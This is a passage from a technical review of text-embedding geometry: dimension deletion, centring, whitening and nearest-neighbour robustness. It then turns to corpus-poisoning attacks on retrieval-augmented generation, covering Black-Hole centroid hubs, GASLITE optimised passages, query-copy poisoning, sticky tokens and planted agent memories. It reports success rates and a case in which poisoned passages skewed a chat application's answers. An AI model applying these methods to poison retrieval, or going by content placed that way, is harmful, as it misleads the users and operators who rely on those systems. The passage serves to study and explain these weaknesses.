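Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted random coordinates from the embeddings of six encoders and tested the shortened embeddings on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They report that deleting half the coordinates reduced performance by less than 10%. For comparison, they also kept only the leading half of the principal directions. The table gives the share of the original retrieval score that remained.

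| Encoder | Random half of the coordinates | Leading half of the principal directions |
|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral (smaller test) | 99.6% | 100.6% |
| MPNet | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9% | 100.2% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| E5-large | 95.9% | 90.6% |
| Contriever | 87.3% | 77.3% |

Contriever is an exception to the main result, losing 12.7%. For four of the six encoders, the lower-variance half of the directions contributed less than 1% of the score.

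Random deletion amounts to a very long query shift. When a system keeps half the coordinates, a document's score is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}q_id_i=\tfrac12\,(q+\delta)\cdot d,\qquad \delta_i=\begin{cases}+q_i & \text{if coordinate } i \text{ is kept}\\ -q_i & \text{if it is deleted.}\end{cases}$$

The factor of one half doesn't affect the ranking, and the shift $\delta$ is exactly as long as the query itself. But its signs are random, so it lies almost at right angles to the difference between any two documents. With 1,024 coordinates of similar size and two documents 0.8 apart, it typically changes their score gap by about 0.025. A shift of the same length aimed at that pair would change the gap by 0.8. (A system that uses cosine also rescales the shortened document vectors, which alters the scores a little more.)

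The finding is therefore good evidence that rankings are robust to large random shifts. It provides no evidence about low-variance directions, because random deletion removes part of every principal direction at once.

Takeshita and colleagues first suspected that anisotropy made half the coordinates redundant. To test this, they trained T5 and BERT contrastively and examined checkpoints saved during training. T5's embeddings became more isotropic and better at retrieval, but embeddings with half their coordinates removed always kept between about 98% and 102% of the full embeddings' score.

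Their own explanation is that many coordinates harm retrieval. Deleting one coordinate at a time raised the retrieval score for 308 of E5-large's 1,024 coordinates and 595 of MPNet's 768. Chance could produce much of this pattern, since deleting a single coordinate changes the average score by only about a tenth of a point. No coordinate was harmful in all 13 datasets, and somewhat more than 20% of MPNet's were harmful in five. If every coordinate had a 40% chance of appearing harmful in each dataset, 22% would appear harmful in exactly five.

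Some encoders also store more useful information in their early coordinates because they are trained with Matryoshka learning, which requires the first 64 or 128 coordinates to work as an embedding by themselves. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that, in three such models, the first coordinates were better than shuffled coordinates or the last ones at placing texts from the same category near each other.

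### Centring queries as well as documents

Something other than the deleted directions may explain the poor results for E5-large and Contriever. Takeshita and colleagues computed the principal directions from 20,000 sentences written for inference tasks, which differ from the documents in the retrieval tests. They also used scikit-learn, which subtracts the mean vector from everything it transforms, including the queries.

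Subtracting the mean $\mu$ from the documents alone leaves a dot-product ranking unchanged, because every score falls by the same $q\cdot\mu$. Subtracting $\mu$ from the query as well gives

$$(q-\mu)\cdot(x-\mu)=q\cdot x-\mu\cdot x-q\cdot\mu+\lVert\mu\rVert^2.$$

Centring both the query and the documents lowers the scores of documents closest to the mean direction relative to the others, because it subtracts $\mu\cdot x$, which differs between documents. Suppose $x$ leads $y$ by 0.80 to 0.79, while $\mu\cdot x$ is 0.60 and $\mu\cdot y$ is 0.55. After centring, $y$ leads by 0.04. The ranking is certain to stay the same only if $\mu\cdot x$ is equal for all documents, as in the three-coordinate example, where it is always 0.64. Rescaling the centred documents to length 1 can also change the order, even if the query is not centred.

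*SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026), a paper on protecting stored embeddings, measured separately how centring embeddings and deleting directions affect retrieval. An earlier version of the system had centred both query and document embeddings and deleted half the directions, and its developers had blamed the whole loss in retrieval quality on the deletion. The tests used two multilingual E5 encoders, e5-base with 768 directions and e5-small with 384. The table gives the change in nDCG@10, in points out of 100.

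| Collection | e5-base, both sides centred | e5-base, half the directions deleted | e5-small, both sides centred | e5-small, half the directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | −5.1 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −4.9 |
| NFCorpus | −2.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| ArguAna | −8.0 | −0.8 | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Wikipedia, Swahili | −1.9 | −1.2 | −3.6 | −5.3 |
| Wikipedia, Bengali | −3.1 | −1.6 | −3.3 | −3.9 |

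In every collection, centring the queries harmed retrieval with e5-base more than deleting 384 directions did. Centring only the documents left the order of results unchanged for every query Kurilenko checked.

These are the cleanest measurements of what the lower-variance half contributes, because the query is uncentred in the deletion columns. The contribution is at most 1.6 points for the larger encoder and between 1.2 and 5.3 for the smaller one. These measurements also cast some doubt on other deletion experiments that centre both sides. The SciFact results for MiniLM are probably still reliable, since that encoder has almost no common component to subtract.

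Centring both sides does not always hurt retrieval. *Spectral Tempering* centres both throughout, and gte-Qwen2-7B's score on Natural Questions did not fall. Centring can also help when a system stores only the sign of each coordinate to save space. A coordinate whose mean is far from zero has the same sign in nearly every document, so its sign carries almost no information. In *Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval* (2026), subtracting the documents' mean before taking signs improved retrieval for every encoder. With 64 signs per document, the BGE encoder's score rose from 15.7 to 18.8 points.

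### Rescaling and the noise floor

Deletion reduces a direction's weight to zero, while whitening raises the weight of the low-variance directions. To choose between these extremes, *Spectral Tempering* uses its noise floor $\sigma^2$ to compute a signal-to-noise ratio for each direction:

$$\text{SNR}(i)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_i-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the system keeps $k$ directions, the whitening exponent is

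$$\gamma(k)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{SNR}(k)}{\text{SNR}(k_{\text{knee}})}\right),$$

where $k_{\text{knee}}$ is the rank at which the ratio stops falling steeply and begins to level off. Suppose the noise floor is 0.0001 and the eigenvalue at the knee is 0.0021, which gives a ratio of 20. If the last retained direction has an eigenvalue of 0.0004, its ratio is 3, and the exponent is 0.15. The system then whitens only slightly.

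The table shows nDCG@10 on Natural Questions for jina-embeddings-v4, which scores 61.6 with all its 2,048 coordinates.

| Directions or coordinates kept | 768 | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random coordinates | 60.4 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 35.9 |
| Leading directions, not whitened | 61.9 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 |
| Leading directions, fully whitened | 56.2 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
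| Leading directions, adaptive exponent | 62.1 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 49.8 |

Full whitening works better with 256 directions than with 768. Adding the other 512 lowers the score by 1.6 points when whitening gives them equal weight, but raises it by 1.8 points when they keep their natural weight. These directions evidently hold some useful information, but only enough to justify a small weight in the ranking. With 64 directions, whitening adds 6.6 points, because all 64 carry a strong signal and the largest few would otherwise dominate.

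Calling the floor "noise" is an interpretation. The floor is an average of small eigenvalues, and a direction that distinguishes a few rare documents would also have a small eigenvalue. *Spectral Tempering* uses the ratio only as a rough guide to which directions carry signal.

A search over all exponents for gte-Qwen2-7B found that the best values for the five sizes, from 768 directions down to 64, were 0.15, 0.25, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95. Above 0.5, low-variance directions become the more sensitive ones. Tuning for quality pushed the exponent past that point only after the system had discarded at least 96% of the directions, including the flattest. However, at 128 directions the formula gave 0.96 when the best exponent was 0.55, and the score fell by only 0.11 points, so an operator could whiten much more than necessary and see no change in an ordinary benchmark.

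### Removing the leading directions

The deletion formula also predicts that the leading directions have an outsized influence on scores. Parupudi tested this with 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, using sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. He called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. Nine of the encoders, mostly plain language models, were crowded, and the other ten were well spread.

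The best alternative to cosine raised the correlation with the labels by an average of only 0.001 on the well-spread encoders, but by 0.055 on the crowded ones. Almost all of the larger gain could be had with a rank-based measure, which replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then correlates the ranks. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (90, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine above 0.999 because the first coordinate is so much larger than the others. Their rank correlation is only 0.2 because ranks ignore how much larger it is.

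The share of variance in the most variable coordinate predicted the gain far better than IsoScore did, with a linear correlation of 0.95 compared with about 0.55. A few dominant directions harm cosine similarity, but IsoScore also reflects how the remaining variance is distributed.

Parupudi then removed principal directions and measured the correlation between cosine and the labels.

| Encoders | Nothing removed | Top direction removed | Top ten removed |
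|---|---|---|---|
| Nine crowded | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.417 |
| Ten well spread | 0.602 | – | about 0.588 |

Removing the top ten directions also erased 87% of the alternatives' advantage on the crowded encoders. Removing ten random directions erased only 10%, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top directions lowers the correlation because those directions contain useful information.

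These tests used sentence pairs rather than search. Most encoders built for search produce well-spread embeddings, though E5-Mistral does not. In encoders like E5-Mistral, the directions that most distort similarity scores are the ones with the highest variance.

### Disturbing the stored vectors

Compression slightly changes every stored document vector, so it shows how many nearest neighbours stay the same despite small errors. Kurilenko centred the e5-small embeddings of 20,000 documents, kept 192 leading directions, and compressed the result with product quantisation. This method cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the closest entry in a short codebook.

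| Bytes per vector | Mean cosine between original and compressed vector | Top-ten neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.953 | 67% |
| 36 | 0.904 | 53% |
| 24 | 0.837 | 38% |

A third of the neighbours changed despite a cosine of 0.953, but 97% of the true top ten stayed within the compressed top 40.

A component shared by all the vectors would make the same disturbance look even smaller. If it accounts for 0.8 of each vector's squared length, only the remaining 0.2 distinguishes the documents. A cosine of 0.953 between the centred vectors then corresponds to about $1-0.2\times0.047=0.99$ between the full ones. High cosine similarity between an original and an altered vector is therefore weak evidence that the two have the same neighbours, especially for an encoder such as E5.

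Other disturbances leave search results largely intact. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) showed that an insider with write access could hide data in stored embeddings by changing them slightly. The altered vectors stayed close to the originals in cosine similarity, and ordinary users' searches still worked normally. Wanger tested five embedding models and more than 26,000 chunks of text from two public collections. Retrieval tolerated only part of the alteration that was mathematically possible, so the result applies to small changes chosen to preserve retrieval.

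The differences between the twenty leading documents span at most 19 dimensions. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, a query can therefore move in at least 1,005 independent directions without changing the score gaps among those documents, or their order. Similarly, a change to a stored vector affects a query's score only through the part of the change that lies along the query. Wanger did not report how the changes were divided between high- and low-variance directions, so his results don't show which are safer to change.

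In one setting, deleting low-variance directions provably corrects a ranking disturbed by noise. Kannan, Shin and Woodruff (2026), in *SVD Provably Denoises Nearest Neighbor Data*, consider documents and a query that lie exactly in an unknown $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then disturbs every coordinate. Their method splits the documents into two halves, finds the $k$ leading directions of each half, and projects the other half and the query onto them. It returns the document nearest to the query after projection.

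The noise adds about $2d\sigma^2$ to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{8d}$. Only the random variation does harm, because the average increase is nearly the same for all documents. Projection replaces $d$ with $k$, so keeping 64 of 1,024 directions cuts the standard deviation to a quarter and lets the search tolerate about twice as much noise per coordinate. If the true nearest neighbour is at distance 1, the method works up to a noise level of order $1/k^{1/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Kannan and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably find the neighbour when the noise is far above $1/k^{1/4}$.

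The theorem requires every other document to be farther from the query than the nearest one by a fixed proportion. It also requires the true data to vary substantially in all $k$ directions, since otherwise the method can't distinguish the weakest ones from noise. Finally, the discarded directions must contain only noise, but deleting low-variance directions from MiniLM and e5-small lowered the quality of the results.

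Kannan and colleagues confirmed the advantage on GloVe word vectors and images of handwritten digits, but only after adjusting the data to meet the assumptions. They reduced both datasets to 30 dimensions and made all other items at least 5% farther from the query than its nearest neighbour. Unmodified text embeddings rarely have a gap that large. At an intrinsic dimension of 36, only about 17% of documents have a second neighbour at least 5% farther away than the first.

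## How can inserted documents exploit the geometry?

In corpus poisoning, an attacker inserts a document whose vector outscores the real documents for the queries the attacker cares about. This vector can lie far from every real document, so the attacker isn't limited to making small shifts to existing vectors.

An attacker who knows the exact query can get a document retrieved by placing its vector close to the query's. Reaching many different queries takes a hub, a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. Hubs also arise naturally, and *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) describes hubness as a concentration of reverse-nearest-neighbour counts, meaning that a few vectors appear in a large share of all nearest-neighbour lists. A deliberate hub can be much stronger. In an attack on image search cited by *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), Zhang and colleagues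 needed only 100 text queries to build a hub, and a single hub could rank first for 84% of the test queries.

### Why a central vector is close to many queries

For embeddings of length 1, the mean cosine $c$ is the squared length of the mean vector $\mu$. Rescaling the mean to length 1 gives the normalised centroid $h=\mu/\lVert\mu\rVert$, and the average cosine between the embeddings and $h$ is

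$$\mu\cdot h=\lVert\mu\rVert=\sqrt c.$$

Since $c$ lies between 0 and 1, its square root is larger than $c$. For E5-base, Chen and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.743 between single tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The average cosine with the centroid is therefore $\sqrt{0.743} \approx 0.862$, about three standard deviations above the mean for random pairs.

The three-coordinate example shows where this lead comes from. Every document has a first coordinate of 0.8 and an individual part of length 0.6, so the normalised centroid is (1, 0, 0). The centroid scores 0.8 for every query of the same form, while a random document averages 0.64. About 35% of the documents beat the centroid, because individual parts with only two coordinates often point roughly the same way as the query's. If the individual parts were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, fewer than one document in 200,000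 would beat it.

More generally, suppose all vectors have the same component $\sqrt c$ along the shared direction, and their individual parts have a participation ratio of $P$. The centroid's lead over a random document, in standard deviations of the score, is then

$$\frac{\sqrt c-c}{(1-c)/\sqrt P}=\frac{\sqrt c}{1+\sqrt c}\,\sqrt P.$$

Anisotropy from a larger common component increases the lead, while anisotropy from variance concentrated in fewer directions reduces it. The table applies the formula to four of Parupudi's sentence measurements.

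| Encoder | Mean cosine | Participation ratio | Centroid's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 142 | 1.4 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 33 | 2.2 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 128 | 4.0 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 122 | 5.0 |

For comparison, the best of a million random documents scores about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. E5-Mistral has a larger common component than BGE-large, but its central vector has a smaller lead because a few directions hold most of the variance. These estimates cover only random competitors. Relevant documents score far above random ones, so a hub should do best on queries that have no good match in the collection.

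The result of this calculation comes from the common component. This shared direction may also have low variance, as in the three-coordinate example. The centroid then gains similarity to every query because all queries have a large coordinate in that direction and the centroid's is larger than any real document's.

### The Black-Hole attack

The centre of a collection is almost empty. In many dimensions, nearly all vectors are at about the same distance from the centre, so hardly any lie close to it. Li and colleagues confirmed this with real embeddings in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, both for whole collections and for individual clusters. A vector in the centre is therefore a new point rather than a slightly shifted document. With E5-base's cosine of 0.862, a typical text would have to move 0.53 to reach the centre, while a query shift of 0.0071 was enough to swap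 documents A and B.

The Black-Hole attack puts malicious vectors in these empty regions. The attacker does not need to know the queries but must be able to add vectors directly, for example by publishing a poisoned set of ready-made embeddings for others to download. The attacker can attach any text to these vectors, since no encoder has to produce them from it.

If the embeddings have total variance $V$, the squared distance from a document to the centre averages $V$, while the squared distance between two documents averages $2V$. A typical document is therefore about 1.4 times as far from another typical document as it is from the centre. But a search returns the nearest documents rather than typical ones, so it will return a document inserted at the centre only if distances vary little around their average.

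Li and colleagues prove a condition for this, assuming the embeddings follow a single multivariate normal distribution. Simplified, the participation ratio must exceed roughly $\log(n/\delta)$ and the effective rank roughly $\log(1/\delta)$, where $n$ is the number of vectors and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. Uneven variance lowers both the participation ratio and the effective rank, so it works against the attack. A larger collection also makes the condition harder to meet.

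For cosine similarity, they derive a condition on the effective rank $r$:

$$r\gtrsim\frac{2V}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of vectors for which the hub may fail to be nearest, and $\Delta$ is the hub's lead in cosine similarity over the average document. The measured lead was 0.23 to 0.24 for three encoders. This is close to the maximum, because the lead averages $\sqrt c-c$, which can't exceed 0.25.

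Real encoders probably don't meet this condition in large collections. With a lead of 0.23, a million vectors, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the condition requires an effective rank of at least about 400. BGE-large has a participation ratio of 128, so its effective rank is at most 128. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the attack may still work without the proof's guarantee.

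In the experiments, the probability that the centroid of the whole collection is the nearest neighbour was high in small collections and fell as they grew, as predicted. Dividing the collection into clusters of about 100 vectors largely prevented this decline, because each cluster's centroid then competes mainly with the vectors in its own cluster. With clustering, the probability for cosine stayed above 0.74 at every collection size up to 100,000.

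In the main tests, malicious vectors made up about 1% of the collection. When they were placed around a single centroid, they made up about 30% of the top-ten results. Li and colleagues report roughly 80% for vectors placed around cluster centroids, but their detailed results reach that level only for HotpotQA, a collection for questions that combine several facts. The table gives the ranges for three encoders with exact search.

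| Collection | Share of top-ten results | Queries with at least one malicious result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94.4% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

In MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, one per cent is about 88,000 vectors, or up to 29 for each of the more than 3,000 clusters. The vectors for one cluster are enough to fill a top ten.

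A test of clustering quality gives the best evidence that the malicious vectors' central position matters, not just their number. When the clustering procedure sampled only one document per cluster, each "centroid" was in effect an ordinary document, and the malicious vectors took less than 2% of the top-ten results in every collection. With full sampling and the same encoder, they took between 53% and 77%.

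As expected, the attack was weaker when legitimate documents were very similar to the query. It also worsened the answers of a question-answering system built on the poisoned database. The system's score for overlap with the correct answer, out of 100, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set of questions.

An attack that places a document's embedding at the centroid of the whole collection, or of one cluster, relies on the component that the documents in that group share. The embedding matches the group's average along the other directions, so the attack doesn't depend on unusual coordinates there.

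### Aiming at the queries

A vector in the middle of the documents may not be in the middle of the queries. The version of the attack that uses public queries places its vectors at the centres of query clusters instead. With the encoder Contriever, it often did better than the version with access to the database's own vectors.

| Collection | Share of top-ten results, document centroids | Share of top-ten results, public-query centroids |
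|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 53% | 81% |
| MS MARCO | 55% | 39% |
| MS MARCO v2 (138 million documents) | 64% | 82% |

This version exploits the offset between queries and documents, which may or may not lie along low-variance directions.

Most attackers control a document's text but not its vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested what such an attacker can achieve with full access to the encoder. Their method, GASLITE, keeps a malicious message fixed and searches for additional words that bring the whole passage's embedding closer to a target.

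An attacker who wants one passage to match many queries can target the mean of their embeddings. A passage's average score over a set of queries equals its dot product with the mean query, so the unit-length vector with the highest average score points along that mean. This vector is the normalised centroid of the chosen queries. If their mean pairwise cosine is $c$, their average cosine with the centroid is $\sqrt c$, so a centroid is closer to its queries when they share a subject than when they are unrelated.

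Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders on MS MARCO with attackers who knew different amounts about the queries.

| What the attacker knows | Passages inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for every one of 50 queries, with all nine encoders |
| The subject and a sample of queries about it | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of unseen queries on average, with six of nine encoders |
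| A broad sample of 25,000 queries | 100 | In the top ten for 5–20% of unseen queries, with most encoders |

The second attacker had half the queries on each of eight subjects, such as vaccines or mortgages, and Ben-Tov and Sharif measured success on the other half. Ten passages make up about one millionth of the collection, a far smaller share than in the Black-Hole tests. With a single passage, the third attacker never reached the top ten. One vector apparently can't be close enough to thousands of unrelated queries to outrank the best of 8.8 million passages.

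To find out whether the text or the target limited the attack, they also inserted ideal vectors that lay exactly at the centroids of the query groups. For queries about one subject, GASLITE's passages achieved most of the ideal vectors' success with every encoder. The difficulty of writing suitable text therefore accounts for only part of the failures. The rest arise because even a perfect centroid is too far from some queries. (The ideal vectors are not an upper limit, since another way of grouping the queries might work better.)

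The passages also worked outside the test collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif created ten that disparaged Harry Potter and added them to the text of the novels in OpenWebUI, a chat application that uses RAG. The application retrieved at least one of them for 65% of 20 new questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative. Without the optimised words, the message was retrieved for 5% of the questions and changed none of the answers.

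An attacker may not need access to the encoder's weights. *TROPT* (2026) describes an attack that targets the average query embedding of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outsiders can use only through a paid API.

Against encoders that rank by cosine similarity, GASLITE exploits the component that the targeted queries' embeddings share. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that encoders with a higher mean cosine similarity were easier to attack, though this is a correlation across a few models.

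### How close text can get to a chosen point

The attack on a single known query has one fixed vector as its target, so it shows how close a passage's embedding can get to a chosen point. The table gives the average cosine between the query and the passage for the five encoders that rank by cosine. The distances are calculated from these averages.

| Encoder | Cosine, message alone | Cosine, with optimised words | Distance, message alone | Distance, with optimised words |
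|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.974 | 1.40 | 0.23 |
| E5-base | 0.685 | 0.971 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.957 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| MPNet | 0.001 | 0.955 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.832 | 1.29 | 0.58 |

The final cosines for MiniLM and E5 are almost equal, but the optimised words removed 84% of the distance to the query in MiniLM, compared with 70% in E5. An unrelated message already has a cosine of 0.685 with the query in E5, largely because of the common component.

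None of the passages came very close to their targets. Even a distance of 0.23 is many times the length of the query shifts that can swap two similar documents. The passages ranked first because the legitimate documents were even farther away. In E5, a passage that repeated the query after the message had an average cosine of 0.881 and ranked first for 27% of queries, so the best real documents probably score around 0.88 or somewhat higher.

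Ben-Tov and Sharif report only the total similarity, so these results don't show whether an attacker can find text whose embedding has a chosen coordinate along a low-variance direction. If an error of 0.24 were spread evenly over E5-base's 768 dimensions, it would be only about 0.009 in each, less than half the standard deviation of 0.02 in the earlier examples. If most of the error fell along a few low-variance directions, the attacker would have little control over those coordinates.

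*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack, in which the attacker tries to generate nonsense text that an encoder will place where a real document is. The method alters the real document's token vectors so that they stand for different words but stay close to their original positions, and a second model turns the result back into text. The attacker doesn't need to know any queries, because the nonsense document should be retrieved for the same queries as the real one.

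They tested this on the encoder SimLM with up to 100 queries from each of six test sets, copying the top document for each query. The copy reached the top ten in 32% to 50% of cases. An older method, which replaces words one at a time, succeeded in 45% to 77% of cases but took about four times as long and produced much less natural text. They also report success rates of up to 99%, but by a lenient definition. A copy only has to outrank the lowest-ranked relevant document, and some queries have dozens of relevant documents.

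In one example, a nonsensical copy of the question "How do I set up a VPN?" had a similarity of 0.88 to the original. If that is a cosine, the two vectors are about 0.49 apart. If the original scores 0.90 for some query and the rest of the copy's vector is unrelated to that query, the copy scores only about 0.79, which may be too low for the top ten. A drop like this would explain why many copies failed.

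Each copy in this attack occupies a populated part of the space and competes for roughly the same queries as its original, so the attack needs neither a hub nor a common component. The published similarities don't show in which directions the copies differ from their originals.

### Adding text to a copied query

An attacker can also place a document close to a known query by copying the query into it and adding the malicious message. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this method on medical search in 225 set-ups, combining three document collections, three encoders, five sets of questions and five kinds of added text. They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned document was among the top two results for its question.

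Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. They were lowest, at around 60%, for biomedical yes-or-no questions with Contriever. For questions from US medical licensing exams, they were at least 95% with every encoder. When GPT-4 reworded the questions before the search, the rate was still about 80% in most set-ups.

Xian and colleagues explain this with a property they call orthogonal augmentation. If the embeddings of a query $q$ and an added text are close to right angles, adding the text moves the embedding from $f(q)$ to $f(q)+v$, where $v$ is roughly at right angles to $f(q)$. The dot product with the query then hardly changes:

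$$f(q)\cdot\big(f(q)+v\big)\approx f(q)\cdot f(q).$$

The measured angle between the query's embedding and the shift averaged 92.5 to 99.1 degrees for two encoders. An angle above 90 degrees should give a negative dot product, but some of the measured dot products are small and positive. Either way, the shift is nearly at right angles to the query.

The legitimate documents were much farther from the query. With Contriever, they were typically at about 70 degrees to it, and their dot product with it was only 15% to 28% of the query's dot product with itself, so a poisoned document could lose more than half its score and still outrank them.

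The near-right angles are not especially remarkable, because a random shift in Contriever's 768 dimensions typically lies within about two degrees of a right angle to any given vector. If the embeddings had unit length, the angle would always be 90 degrees plus half the angle between the old and new embeddings, so a result near 90 degrees would mean only that the embedding had moved a short way.

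The explanation also depends on ranking by dot product. If $v$ is as long as $f(q)$ and at right angles to it, adding $v$ to $f(q)$ leaves the dot product with $f(q)$ unchanged but lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.71. So with a cosine encoder, the added text must not move the embedding more than a moderate distance. This may be why the method is less reliable for short queries. MS MARCO's queries average about six words, and when Ben-Tov and Sharif appended the query to their message, the passage reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries, depending on the encoder. Xian and colleagues likewise suspect that longer questions are easier to exploit because the added text changes their meaning less.

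The inserted document scores highly in this attack mainly because it contains a copy of the query. The added text barely lowers the score because it shifts the document's embedding in directions nearly perpendicular to the query. Those directions could have low variance, but a high-variance direction can also be perpendicular to a particular query. Xian and colleagues measured the angle between the shift and the query, but not the documents' variance along the shift, so their results don't favour either possibility.

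### Long vectors

Ranking by dot product favours long vectors when vector lengths vary. An attacker can therefore raise a document's positive scores by lengthening its vector, without aligning it more closely with the queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE's optimised passages had much longer vectors than ordinary passages, although the search had no separate instruction to lengthen them. They also found that encoders on which the vectors grew longer were easier to attack. With Contriever, the optimised passages for a known query scored 3.45 on average, compared with 1.41 for passages that repeated the query. One passage reached Contriever's top ten for all unseen queries on a subject.

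A further test supports the role of vector length. In this test, the search penalised long vectors so that more passages would pass a filter based on the longest legitimate vector. After filtering, ten passages reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries with a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, whereas the unrestricted attack had succeeded almost completely on that encoder. The penalty may also have made the search harder, so shorter vectors may not explain the whole drop.

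Much of the success of attacks on Contriever comes from the length of the inserted documents' embedding vectors. Many earlier studies used Contriever as their main or only target, so their success rates may not apply to encoders that rank by cosine, which ignores vector length.

### Sticky tokens

Some words and word fragments disturb embeddings without any optimisation. Chen and colleagues call a token sticky if inserting it repeatedly into one of two sentences pulls their similarity towards the average similarity between the model's tokens. In the encoder sentence-T5-base, adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" several times moves most similarities towards 0.8. They found 868 such tokens in 40 models. About 22% contain characters outside the English alphabet, and 7% are markers with functions such as ending a text.

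The effect on search varies greatly. The table gives retrieval quality on NFCorpus after inserting ordinary or sticky tokens, along with each model's mean cosine for single tokens.

| Encoder | Mean cosine | No insertion | Ordinary tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-base | about 0.8 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| Instructor-base | 0.84 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| SimCSE-BERT-base | 0.59 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
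| E5-base | 0.74 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.0 |

Chen and colleagues conjecture that anisotropy makes sticky tokens possible, because the tokens may pull a text towards a focal point in a narrow cone. They did not test this, and the results in the table give it little support. E5-base has a large common component but lost almost none of its score, while SimCSE has a smaller one and lost a third.

The size of the pull is also reason to doubt that "lucrarea" moves a text to the normalised centroid. If it did, the text's average cosine with other texts would be $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, assuming that sentences have the same mean cosine as tokens. Instead, the similarities settle near 0.8, as expected for an ordinary unrelated text. The token may just drown out the sentence's meaning. In sentence-T5-base, sticky tokens did receive an unusually large share of the other tokens' attention.

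Sticky tokens are therefore a poor way to promote a document. A document has to outscore nearly all of a collection to reach the top ten, and an average score would place it above only about half. Sticky tokens could still make a relevant document harder to find by lowering its high score to an average one. The common component determines the value the similarities move towards, but Chen and colleagues' results don't show that it causes the movement, or that low-variance directions play any part.

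## Are more anisotropic models less robust?

A large common component should make an encoder easier to poison, because a central vector is then close to many queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw signs of this when they tested GASLITE on different encoders and found E5 consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM. The table covers the five encoders in their main tests that rank by cosine. The last three columns give the share of unseen queries for which at least one inserted passage reached the top ten.

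| Encoder | Cosine between a query and an unrelated message | One passage, queries on one subject | Ten passages, queries on one subject | 100 passages, queries on any subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 0.17 | 51% | 79% | 19% |
| E5-base | 0.69 | 43% | 70% | 10% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 17% | 45% | 3% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 12% | 38% | 1% |
| MPNet | 0.00 | 5% | 27% | 0.5% |

The encoders rank in the same order in all three attacks, but some of the differences are small. With one passage, the standard deviation of success rates across the eight subjects was about 10 points for E5, GTR-T5 and MiniLM, which makes the difference between GTR-T5 and MiniLM uncertain, but not the one between E5 and MiniLM.

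Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that if an encoder spreads queries over a wide region, an attacker needs more passages to cover it. They present this as a hypothesis and leave causation to future research. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend for an attack that plants false memories in AI agents. The attack worked better on encoders that give random texts similar embeddings, such as E5 and Arctic, than on more isotropic ones such as MPNet.

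Arctic looks like an exception in the table because it was the easiest to attack but gives an unrelated message a fairly low score. That score depends on how well the mean query aligns with the mean document. If Arctic's queries share a large component that its documents lack, the message would score low even though the queries lie close together, which makes them easier for an attacker to cover.

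Another of Ben-Tov and Sharif's results favours some kind of geometric explanation. Their ideal vectors, which needed no text, also succeeded far more often with some encoders than with others, so the differences between encoders can't come only from how hard it is to write suitable text for each one.

However, measured vulnerability depends on the attack as well as the encoder. When the attacker knew the exact query, an older optimisation method got its text into the top ten every time with MiniLM and MPNet but only 35% of the time with E5, although E5 is usually more vulnerable than the other two. GASLITE succeeded every time with all three. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute most of the older method's failures to the fact that its optimised tokens often changed when the attacker converted them to text and the encoder tokenised that text again.

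The five encoders differ in more than their geometry. The two that were hardest to attack, MiniLM and MPNet, belong to the same "all" series from the Sentence Transformers project, so their shared training could explain their robustness.

### Misspelt and reworded queries

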